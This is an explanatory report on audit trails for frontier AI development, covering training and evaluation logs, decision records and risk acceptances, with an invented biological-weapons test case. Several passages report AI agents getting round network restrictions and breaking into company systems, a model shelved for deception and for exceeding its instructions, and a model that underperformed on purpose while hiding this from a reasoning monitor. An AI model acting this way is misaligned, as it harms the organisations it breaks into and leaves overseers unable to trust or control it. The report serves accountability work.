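# Audit trails for safety-critical decisions in AI development

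## What an audit trail is and why it is proposed for AI developers

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later reconstruct and check them. Accountants keep one to support the totals in a ledger, hospitals log who opened a patient's file, and airliners carry flight data recorders. Since 2020, researchers have proposed that companies building AI systems keep one too. Some more recent proposals are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their audit trails would cover how they train and test a model, who approves its release and why, and which known risks they accept.

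In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define an audit trail as a record that includes technical information, such as data versions, configurations and test results, as well as organisational decisions. The organisational part covers the owners of each decision, their approvals, the limits they set on a model's use, and any waivers (recorded, limited permissions to depart from a standard safety requirement). The three authors also want the trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes or deletions even if nothing prevented them.

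### The events in a model's life

A training run adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well, which often takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of those numbers at a given moment. Training often continues after a checkpoint is saved, so the copy that testers examine can differ from the one that customers receive. If a record names only "the model", readers can't tell from it which copy was tested.

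An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of questions about growing dangerous pathogens. Frontier developers choose many of their evaluations under a safety framework. Each developer publishes its own framework, with rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a result reaches a limit.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) observes that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, and that outsiders have little oversight of this use. For these models, the developer's own records may be the only ones that exist.

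Nearly every proposal mentions hashes. A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. If a company gives an outsider the hash of a test result, the outsider learns nothing about the result, but can check a year later whether the file the company then produces is the original.

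### Release summaries and experiment logs

When developers release a model, they usually publish a model card, or a longer system card, which summarises what the model can do, how they tested it and where it falls short. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents snapshots because staff compile them by hand from internal notes and dashboards, and they describe the model as it stood at one release. A card might give the model's score on a biology test, but it would not normally show how many times the developer ran the test or who disputed the result.

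Machine-learning teams use tracking software to log the settings, data, code version and scores of each training run. These logs are far more detailed than any card, because engineers need them to reproduce their own work, but they usually don't record who approved a change, under what conditions or why.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's risk team wants to know which version of the model was in use at the time, what instructions it had been given, and who had approved it for those customers. That information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An audit trail would record the approval as an event with a date, an owner and a stated reason, in the same sequence as the training run and the test.

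### How the proposal developed

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report whose first author was Miles Brundage, is an early proposal for AI audit trails. It argues that AI systems lack traceable logs of how people defined, designed, built and ran them, which makes it hard to hold anyone to later claims about those systems. It recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish the results free of charge. Code histories and logs of training runs already held much of the necessary information, but AI had no counterpart to IEC 61508, a functional-safety standard that nuclear power and many other industries follow.

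A few months earlier, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for a company's own auditors to examine a product before launch. It includes an "algorithmic design history file", which would let auditors reconstruct the key decisions in the product's development. The file is modelled on the design history file that US law requires medical device makers to keep. The paper's worked examples are a smile detector for photo booths and a screening tool for child abuse, so it mostly concerns social harms rather than threats such as biological weapons. Two of its observations also apply to such threats. Documentation is sometimes missing, and auditors may have to get it written after the fact or write it themselves. Internal auditors also share an interest with the company they audit.

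*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) presents traceability as a principle that requires establishing how a system worked, how it came to be built and for what purpose, and that ties records of these to the decisions people made. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which deals with software written by AI agents, notes that organisations approximate traceability with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. These links connect a decision to the evidence its makers cited, but they do not show whether that evidence was good enough.

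Some record-keeping rules and principles concern what an AI system does once it is running. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's legal requirement that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that authorised people should be able to reconstruct what an AI agent did and decided. Logs like these are valuable after an incident, but they need not record why the company let the system run.

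Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that outside checks on frontier AI companies mostly covered narrow technical matters, such as a particular model's capacity for cyberattacks. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking whether the companies followed their own safety frameworks. They propose that internal auditors examine board oversight, the approval steps before a release, and the rules for overriding an objection. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should have access to a developer's governance records and staff as well as its models. They grade the confidence an audit can give on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Ojewale and colleagues proposed a common schema for recording events and wrote a small open-source library to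 show that it could work. The library is a proof of concept for ordinary development tools, and a trial at a frontier developer would be a much harder test.

### What the records are for

The most familiar purpose of an audit trail is accident investigation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A trace can therefore exist for some time before anyone understands what it means. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four,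 in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. This search was possible only because the transcripts had been stored. Ojewale and colleagues concede that even a well-kept trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

Outsiders also want to check what companies claim. Brundage and colleagues call this verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and distinguish it from evaluation, which measures or characterises something. They argue that public documents seldom give the precise conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Without the underlying records, a published score is close to impossible to verify.

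The case for using records to assign responsibility is partly legal. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give the example of medicine, where an injured patient often cannot establish whether the clinician was careless or part of an AI tool malfunctioned. They also argue that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal weight in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. From this they conclude that good documentation makes a responsible developer less exposed to lawsuits. That seems right when the documents are favourable to the developer. But a plaintiff could use a written objection that an executive overrode as evidence, so the prospect of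 litigation also gives companies a reason to write less.

The most ambitious claim is that records improve decisions while people are still making them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a decision record to exist before anyone acts on the decision. The record states what someone decided, on what evidence and over what objections. A named person then has to answer the objections in writing while stopping is still possible. If staff log an objection afterwards, the record shows that somebody heard it but not that it could have changed anything. They add that a record alone provides only answerability, meaning that the decision's owner can be made to explain it, and that the explanation changes nothing without some prospect of consequences.

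The case for this last purpose rests more on plausible reasoning and analogy with older institutions than on measurement. Ojewale and colleagues leave field experiments on whether audit trails change behaviour to future work. One discouraging precedent is Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

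### An invented case

In a fictional example, a frontier developer tests each new model with 200 questions on making biological weapons. If a model answers 60% or more correctly, the developer's safety framework bars its release unless a named executive records a risk acceptance, which is a decision to go ahead despite a known risk.

| Date in 2026 | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Training team | Ends the training run and saves the final checkpoint |
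| 4 March | Engineers | Start using the model inside the company to write code |
| 9 March | Evaluation team | Runs the biological-weapons test; the model scores 62% (124 of 200) |
| 16 March | Evaluation team | Runs the test again with changed prompts; the model scores 57% (114 of 200) |
| 18 March | Safety lead | Objects by email that the first score should stand |
| 20 March | Executive in charge of releases | Accepts the risk on two conditions: a filter must screen public users' questions about biological weapons, and the evaluation team must repeat the test with the original prompts within 30 days |
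| 24 March | Board | Hears about the decision at a scheduled meeting |
| 31 March | Developer | Releases the model to the public |

The evaluation team may have had an honest reason to change the prompts, such as a fault in the first set that gave away answers, or someone may have wanted a lower score. Chance could also explain the gap. If the 200 questions are a random sample of those the developer might have asked, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so results of 62% and 57% do not clearly place the model on either side of the limit. The safety lead still has a reasonable argument for using the higher score, because a malicious user can try as many wordings as he likes. If the 57% score is the one that counts, the framework did not require a risk acceptance. The executive made one because the safety lead disputed the result.

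If a regulator or court took up the matter a year later, it would look to the developer's records to answer four questions.

The two scores may be recorded in an experiment tracker and the objection only in someone's email, and the board's minutes may not mention the 62%.

Someone could have altered the record after the release, for example by changing the first score to 59% or loosening the executive's conditions. Checking the record against a hash given to an outsider in March would reveal the change.

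A record can be unaltered since the day it was created and still be false, for example if the evaluation team ran the second test on an earlier checkpoint than the one the developer released.

Checking the records in a file does not reveal whether any are missing. A file containing only the 16 March test would hold a genuine score for the right checkpoint and a matching hash, but nothing in it would indicate that there had also been a test on 9 March.

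## Records of training runs and evaluations

Almost everything in a training run or a test happens in software, so programs can write most of the audit trail's entries, and people only need to add the reasons for what they did. Ojewale and colleagues built on this idea in a design with three layers. One captures events, one stores them in order, and one lets auditors search the entries and check them for changes.

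### How programs record events

The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code that engineers attach to the tools they already use. When a training job starts or saves a checkpoint, the emitter sends an entry to the trail in a fixed format. Engineers don't have to write these entries by hand, but the trail will have no entry for a test that someone runs from a separate script without an emitter.

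| Stage | Event types | Details in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation | FineTuneStart, EpochEnd, Evaluation, CheckpointSaved, ArtifactRegistered | Code version, dataset version, settings, scores, hashes of model files |
| Release | DeploymentStarted, DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged, ServingConfigChanged | Prompt templates, text-generation settings, tools, rollbacks |
| Operation | InferenceRequestMetadata, InferenceResponseMetadata, GuardrailTriggered, DriftDetected, IncidentOpened, IncidentResolved | Hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs |

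An epoch is one pass through the training data, and inference is using a trained model to answer requests. People record approvals, waivers and formal statements under separate event types.

All events share a core set of fields: an event ID, a time, the system and the actor behind the event, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form details field, two hashes that link the entry to the one before it, and an optional signature. The identifiers make the trail searchable. An auditor who filters by one model's ID gets the records of its training, tests and release in date order, even though different tools wrote the entries. An industry could add stricter rules, such as requiring an approval before any DeploymentCompleted event. Because the details field is free-form, an entry fits the schema whether a team stores every prompt in it or only a score.

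The accompanying Python library, llm-audit-trail, implements part of this design. An engineer who trains a model with Hugging Face's standard training tool adds a few lines of code, and the library logs the settings and latest scores during training. Other components register datasets, log hashes of requests to a running model, and let managers enter decisions from the command line. The entries go into a text file, one per line, and a checking program reports the first one that doesn't match its hash.

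This shows that a developer can add an audit trail to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, without rebuilding its tools, but not that the approach would work through the crashes and restarts of a frontier training run. The library's automatic evaluation event records little more than a loss or accuracy figure, and an auditor would need far more detail about a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead "modest" but give no measurements. They expect large systems to produce millions of entries, which people could not read without additional software.

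### What a training record contains

The table below extends their list for the first stage of training to what an auditor of a frontier developer would need.

| Item | Contents | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifest | Every dataset, with its source, licence, version, filtering steps and hash | Whether the developer's list includes a given source, such as pathogen research it says it removed |
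| Code version | The exact saved state of the code and of any outside software | Which program the developer says it ran, and whether someone else could run it again |
| Settings | Starting values and every later change, with its time and author | Whether the run followed its plan |
| Checkpoint hashes | A hash for each saved copy, with its time and training step | Whether evaluators tested the same copy that customers received |
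| Computing power | Number and type of chips, hours of use, total operations | Whether the model passes a legal threshold |
| Interruptions and restarts | Time, cause, and the checkpoint from which training resumed | Why the log has gaps, and which checkpoints led to the final model |

Records of a training run need to include changes to its settings, because engineers adjust them during the run. When Meta trained the language model OPT-175B, its engineers lowered gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3 early on to keep training stable. This setting limits how much a single batch of data can change the model. A record of only the starting settings would have given the wrong clipping value for most of the run.

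Restarts are so common that an auditor should be suspicious of a long training log without any. According to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures on Meta's 992-chip cluster led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and probably more than 70 automatic ones. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week on 480 chips, where one chip's failure stopped the whole job. *Leto* (2026) cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, the figure was 73%.

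Engineers can also change the data or settings when they restart a run. They go back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the training that followed it, but checkpoints from the discarded training may remain in storage. Without a record of where training resumed, an evaluator could test one of these, wrongly believing that the released model descends from it.

Checkpoints take far more space than their hashes. Meta stored each of OPT-175B's parameters in two bytes, so one copy of the model takes 350 gigabytes. The running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume add about 1.4 terabytes. The K2 team saved 360 checkpoints of a 65-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, these take about 47 terabytes without the running averages, which would cost roughly $940 a month to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. The 360 hashes would fit into 12 kilobytes. A developer can therefore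 hash every checkpoint and might keep only a few, but nobody can retest a checkpoint after it has been deleted.

### What an evaluation record contains

An evaluation record should start with a plan that the team fixed before it saw any results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before they start work with the model. This guidance from nine countries and the European Union is for outside evaluators, but a developer's own team could follow the same steps. For a dangerous-capability test, the plan would name the questions, the prompts, the number of runs and the score that counts.

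When a plan changes, the record should hold both versions. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), researchers froze and hashed 900 questions on 22 May 2026, before they queried any model. Three days later they amended the legal questions. They kept the original file and published both hashes, so readers can compare the files line by line instead of relying on a description of the change.

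The record must also identify the model by its checkpoint hash and state which safeguards were on, because a filter that blocks answers lowers the score without making the model less knowledgeable. It should include the prompts, the tools available to the model, the limits on answer length and the testing software, which can also affect the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test from two groups of testers who used different software. That gap is three times as large as the one between the two runs in the invented case.

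Every attempt belongs in the record, including those the team abandoned. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that publishing the code of a final experiment lets others repeat it, but doesn't reveal which prompts, models and settings the researchers tried first. The number of attempts matters because chance alone can bring a score under a limit. Suppose a model would answer 62% of all possible questions correctly, and the limit is 60%. On a random sample of 200 questions, the model would score below the limit about one time in four. If the developer drew a new sample for each attempt, the probability of at least one score below the limit would be about 45% after two attempts and 77% after five.

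In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to note which settings they tried and discarded, and why, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), for example, lists each run that the researchers excluded, with the reason, and discloses that they froze one plan only after two early results had come in. One of its archives holds 83 files and takes up about 3 megabytes.

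Raw outputs are the model's complete answers, together with the grader's log if another model marked them. An average score can hide cheating, such as finding the answers online. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reports finding such cases in its own tests by analysing transcripts. Raw outputs are also small enough to keep. A run of 200 answers, each 16,000 tokens (word fragments) long, would take up about 13 megabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

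The evaluation record also needs to include the answer key or marking scheme, the version of any model that graded the answers, and how human graders settled disagreements.

### The two test runs as log entries

In the invented case, a good record of the two biological-weapons tests might include the evaluation team's own explanation for the new prompts.

| Field | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
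| Event ID | BIO-001 | BIO-002 |
| Date | 9 March 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| Actor | Evaluation team, named tester | Evaluation team, named tester |
| Model | Final checkpoint, hash 7c1e… | Final checkpoint, hash 7c1e… |
| Safeguards and tools | Filter off, no tools | Filter off, no tools |
| Plan | Fixed on 6 March: one run with prompt set 1 | Changed on 13 March, after the first result |
| Questions | 200 questions, hash 52d0… | 200 questions, hash 52d0… |
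| Prompts | Set 1, hash a96b… | Set 2, hash e318… |
| Grading | Answer key, version 3 | Answer key, version 3 |
| Score | 124 of 200 (62%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |
| Raw outputs | File hash 0bd4… | File hash f72a… |
| Label | Final | Final, replaces BIO-001 |
| Reason for change | None | Examples in prompt set 1 gave away some answers |

If the developer kept only the second entry, a reader could still tell from its mention of BIO-001 that something was missing. If that entry gave only a date, a checkpoint and a score, the reader would not know that there was an earlier result or that the team changed the prompts after seeing it.

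The reader would also be unable to check the team's explanation. With both sets of raw outputs, an auditor can compare the runs question by question. If the first prompts gave away the answers to a dozen questions, most of the lost points should come from those questions. If the losses are spread across the test, or the model refused to answer more often the second time, the explanation looks weaker.

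The second run also departs from guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which asks evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another set that they have not looked at. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests putting 70–80% of the questions in the first set and the rest in the second. That would leave this team with 40 to 60 of its 200 questions for the final score, and the standard error near 60% would rise from 3.5 percentage points to between 6 and 8. A developer that wants both separate question sets and a firm limit therefore needs many more than 200 questions.

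### Reporting standards

Developers normally publish only a fraction of such a record, and reporting standards try to specify what they should include. The most specific standard for this kind of test is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover how developers report chemical and biological tests in their model cards. They require developers to state whether the model they tested is identical to the one they released, which safeguards were active and how many runs the score is based on. Developers must also report the results of any major variations in the test conditions or state that they tried none, which McCaslin and colleagues hope will discourage cherry-picking. Other criteria cover preregistration and notable disagreements over what the results mean.

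A card that gave only the 57% score and left out the safety lead's objection would fail the criterion on disagreements. It might also fail the criterion on test conditions, but STREAM's examples of a major variation are different safeguards and different tools, so the developer could argue that new wording is a smaller change. STREAM grades only how well a developer reports a test, so a good report of a poor test can get full marks.

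Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Those seven included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and saying what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Seemingly minor choices in test format can also affect results. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that allowed one answer per question. When the test's designers required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill.

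Newer guidance is broader. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026, and the International Network's document builds on that draft. In July, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) drafted templates for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. Batzner and colleagues offer a shared file format that gives each run its own ID, even if its settings match those of an earlier run, so that conflicting results remain visible. They made few fields compulsory so that they could bring in as many old results as possible. That suits a public database, but an audit trail would need stricter rules.

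Current practice falls well short of all these documents. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of reported test results, 78% of results lack at least one detail of the test setup, most often the limit on output length.

### Public training records

Few developers have published their working records. In 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's development notes, including the full day-to-day logbook. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly released models, says that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

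OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with detailed documentation of its training data, filters and training settings. Ojewale and colleagues regard this documentation as good raw material for an audit trail, but it is written as a narrative report. They would turn it into dated events that link each released model file to a particular training run and data mixture.

Marin, an open project to build language models, may be the closest public counterpart to an audit trail of training. It began at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now does most of the development, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Under Marin's contributor guide, each experiment starts as a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a prediction of the outcome. A colleague reviews the code and a small trial before the full run, and the team then adds links to the training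 logs and results. Marin also publishes its failed experiments.

These predictions can be precise. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 2.252 before it launched a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and that the finished model did better. The Marin team recalls in its retrospective that the loss jumped repeatedly during an earlier run, and outsiders argued in public about whether the run was doomed.

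That earlier run produced a 32-billion-parameter model, and one person kept it going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). This is the closest thing to a staffing figure for open record-keeping, but it is only indirect because it describes the work of running the job. It suggests that detailed logs don't require a large department. A frontier developer would have more runs to document and more secrets to protect, and it would also have to record dangerous-capability tests, which are not the main focus of an open project like Marin.

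### Naming AI agents as authors

Ojewale and colleagues' schema has a single field for the actor behind an event. That was adequate when the actor was a person or a simple program, but developers now hand much of their coding and research to AI agents. A single field can't identify both the agent that wrote the code and the engineer responsible for it.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, has a rule for code changes made with an AI agent that would work well here too. A change is tagged "Assisted-by" if a person decided its substance and "Generated-by" if the agent originated it, and either tag is followed by the agent's name and exact model. The agent may not list itself as the author or approve its own work, and a named person must merge the change. Slides from NIST (2026) describe its work on the related problem of how to identify agents and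 authorise their actions.

Agents can also keep research logs. A copy of Marin's agent instructions on SkillsMP, a site that hosts such files, tells agents to use the same experiment ID in the logbook, the training logs and the public discussion. They must post an update at least every six hours, list negative results, and record each decision with its evidence, date and owner. An agent's summary of its own work may be wrong, so a trail should clearly label such summaries and keep them separate from the entries that emitters produce automatically.

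In the invented case, engineers started using the new model to write code on 4 March, five days before its first biological-weapons test. If the evaluation team asked it to help rewrite the prompts, the model influenced its own test. If it also graded the answers, the grades could be biased, since McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favour models from their own family. The entry for 16 March should therefore give the exact version of any model that worked on the prompts or the grading, who assigned the task, and who approved the result.

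## Records of release decisions and accepted risks

The log entries for the two biological-weapons tests show what the evaluation team did, but not why the developer then released the model. The reasons for the release belong in a decision record.

### The fields of a decision record

In the invented case, the executive's record of 20 March might look like this.

| Field | What belongs in it | Entry |
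|---|---|---|
| Question | One decision about one model and one use | Whether to release the final checkpoint (hash 7c1e…) to the public on 31 March |
| Options considered | Every serious alternative, including delay | Release; release with a filter; wait for a third test; do not release |
| Evidence | The exact files the decider saw | BIO-001 (62%); BIO-002 (57%); the safety lead's email of 18 March |
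| Limit applied | The rule, its version and its consequence | A score of 60% or more bars release without a risk acceptance; framework in force on 9 March |
| Decider and authority | A name, and the rule that gives this person the power | Executive in charge of releases, under the framework's clause on exceptions |
| Decision and reason | The choice, and why it beat the alternatives | Release with a filter, accepting the risk as if 62% were the true score |
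| Objections | Who disagreed, and the answer they got | Safety lead: the first score should stand. Answer: the decision assumes that it does |
| Conditions | An owner, a deadline and the consequence of failure for each | Engineers switch on the filter by 31 March; evaluation team repeats the test with the original prompts by 19 April. Consequence of another score over the limit: blank |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends the permission | 30 June, or any change to the model or the filter |
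| Review | Who looks at the decision again, and when | Executive and safety lead, after the repeat test |

Filling in the fields exposes weaknesses in the decision. The evaluation team has until 19 April to repeat the test, but the public gets the model on 31 March, so the result can't affect the release. It could still lead the developer to withdraw the model, but no one has written down which score would trigger that. The filter covers only public users, so the engineers who have had the model since 4 March can use it unfiltered. Because the record lists waiting for a third test as an option, the executive has to explain why they chose not to delay the release by a few weeks.

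The evidence field should point to fixed copies of files, because published figures change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was released with the model on 3 September. On 22 September the company corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had run with a faulty configuration. Anyone reconstructing the release decision needs the earlier figures too, but a link to the current page would lead to the corrected ones.

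The limit needs both a number and a decision that depends on it. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, argues that without such a decision, a threshold merely describes a model. Samadi's template for reviewing public safety claims shares many fields with the table above, including the threshold, evidence, remaining risk and responsible body.

### Approvals, waivers and accepted risks

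Ojewale and colleagues would log approvals, waivers and statements of compliance. A risk acceptance differs from all three, and the invented case could have led to any of the four.

| Type of record | What the signer declares | Possible wording in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The model meets the requirements and may go ahead | "The score of 57% is below the limit. Release approved." |
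| Waiver | A requirement applies, but the team may depart from it within stated limits | "For this model only, the team may use prompts that it changed after seeing a result." |
| Risk acceptance | A known risk remains, and the signer goes ahead anyway | "The model may have reached the limit. I accept the risk on two conditions." |
| Statement of compliance | The company followed a rule | "We followed our safety framework for this release." |

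The label matters because auditors look for exceptions. If the executive had signed an approval based on the 57% score, a search for waivers and risk acceptances would have found nothing, and the release would have looked routine. A statement of compliance is an even less direct record of the decision, since it may be written months later by someone who took no part in the decision.

Waivers also need an expiry date, or they become normal practice. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA managers repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle's booster seals, which later failed. The waivers were recorded, but the records did not reach everyone who needed them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that no system required all levels of management to consider such waivers.

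Safety engineers in fields such as defence and rail deal with this problem partly through a hazard log, a running list of everything they have identified that could cause serious harm. Each entry gives the hazard's causes, its severity and likelihood, the controls against it and their current status. The entry stays open as the design changes, unlike a decision record, which captures one choice on one day.

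Rules on risk sign-off determine who may accept the risk that remains after controls are in place. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades each risk by severity and probability, and higher grades need approval from more senior officials. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's acquisition chief can accept a high one. The official must sign before people or equipment are exposed to the hazard. A hazard that could cause a catastrophe never gets the lowest grade, however improbable, unless engineers eliminate it.

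A frontier developer could keep a hazard log entry for "model helps a novice make a biological weapon" and carry it from one model to the next. Readers could then compare the acceptance of 20 March with earlier ones and see whether the scores that executives accept are gradually rising. A seniority rule might also have taken the decision away from the executive in charge of releases, who is presumably responsible for launch dates. Likelihood grades are harder to carry over from engineering to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from tests and years of use, but nobody has comparable figures for the misuse of a new model, so the grade would rest largely on judgement.

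### Decisions that need a record

Public release is the obvious decision to record, but earlier decisions can matter as much. Ojewale and colleagues would log the approval to start large-scale training, since dangerous abilities develop during the run, before launch. OpenAI made several decisions about training in the summer of 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. A decision record for the restart would list those requirements and name the person who confirmed that the run met them.

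Internal deployment should have its own record because it puts different people and systems at risk. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation, which tested whether the model behaved as intended and could block internal use. OpenAI also restricted access for an initial period and paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards. In the invented case, nobody recorded a decision to let engineers start using the model on 4 March.

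A developer can also change the safety framework itself. If the invented developer raised its limit from 60% to 65% the week after the first test, the model would pass without a risk acceptance. The record of the change should therefore list every model whose pending decision the new text would affect. Frameworks change often enough for readers to lose track. Samadi counts several updates to Anthropic's policy in 2026, and had to correct a research dossier that misdated OpenAI's framework and relied on an outdated version of Google DeepMind's.

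Ending a test early is a decision that is easy to overlook. A team that watches the running score can stop while it is below the limit, so the record should show whether the stopping point was planned. Deadlines can also cut testing short, without any bad intent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, could not complete its evaluations of how well monitors can follow the model when it works as an agent, and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The record should list such gaps as missing evidence for whoever decides on the release.

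Decisions not to release a model need records too. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

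That reason is fairly specific, but a decision record would also include what the bar was, how the model scored against it, who had the authority to stop the launch, and what the company may still do with the model. Customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, but it might still be used internally, and Jain also spoke of keeping development safe inside the company. When a successor scores slightly better, executives could use the record to compare the two cases. With only a memory of "the bar", they might lower it without noticing. A company that documents only its releases will also struggle to prove that its limits have ever stopped a release.

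### Judgements inside a system card

Many judgements never reach an executive because they look like technical details. To make them visible, Martino Lena (2026) proposes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI, should keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. Developers would match their own decisions to the points on the list and explain the principles behind them. The Office would control the list but would not tell developers what to decide.

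The EU's voluntary Code of Practice currently sets out the stages at which developers must disclose information, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. With a common list, the EU's AI Office could compare companies, identify consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. Martino Lena believes a first version could draw on public documents alone. Two of her three examples come from the GPT-6 Astra system card.

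The first concerns refusals, and she describes it accurately. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so when Astra declines to answer a biology question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes, which gives what it calls a "conservative upper bound" on the model's ability. Martino Lena points out that this is a choice between overstating a danger and missing one. She adds that the card presents it no differently from a technical choice. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI gives its reason and states the direction of the error. It also warns that the large jumps in some scores come mostly from safety training rather than new ability.

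The same rule could reverse the result in the invented case. The model missed 86 of the 200 questions in the second run. If only six of those were refusals, counting them as successes would raise the score from 57% to 60%, and the framework would require a risk acceptance.

Martino Lena's other example from the card is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although monitoring its reasoning had become less reliable. The card supports her main point here, but she omits part of OpenAI's pledge. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and monitoring software checks this text for signs of misbehaviour. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

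OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. It also pledged not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning new evidence that the model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This is looser than Martino Lena's account of the pledge, in which OpenAI would accept no further decline. The pledge gives no figure for the limit, so a later model could be harder to monitor and still comply with it.

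This passage is in substance a risk acceptance, with evidence, a reason and an incomplete condition. A regulator's list could prompt the company to supply the missing number, the owner and the expiry date, but it could not ensure that the judgement was good, and a developer might fill each heading with standard phrases. Samadi makes a related distinction between the quality of a document and confidence in the evidence behind it, and would score the two separately.

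### Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

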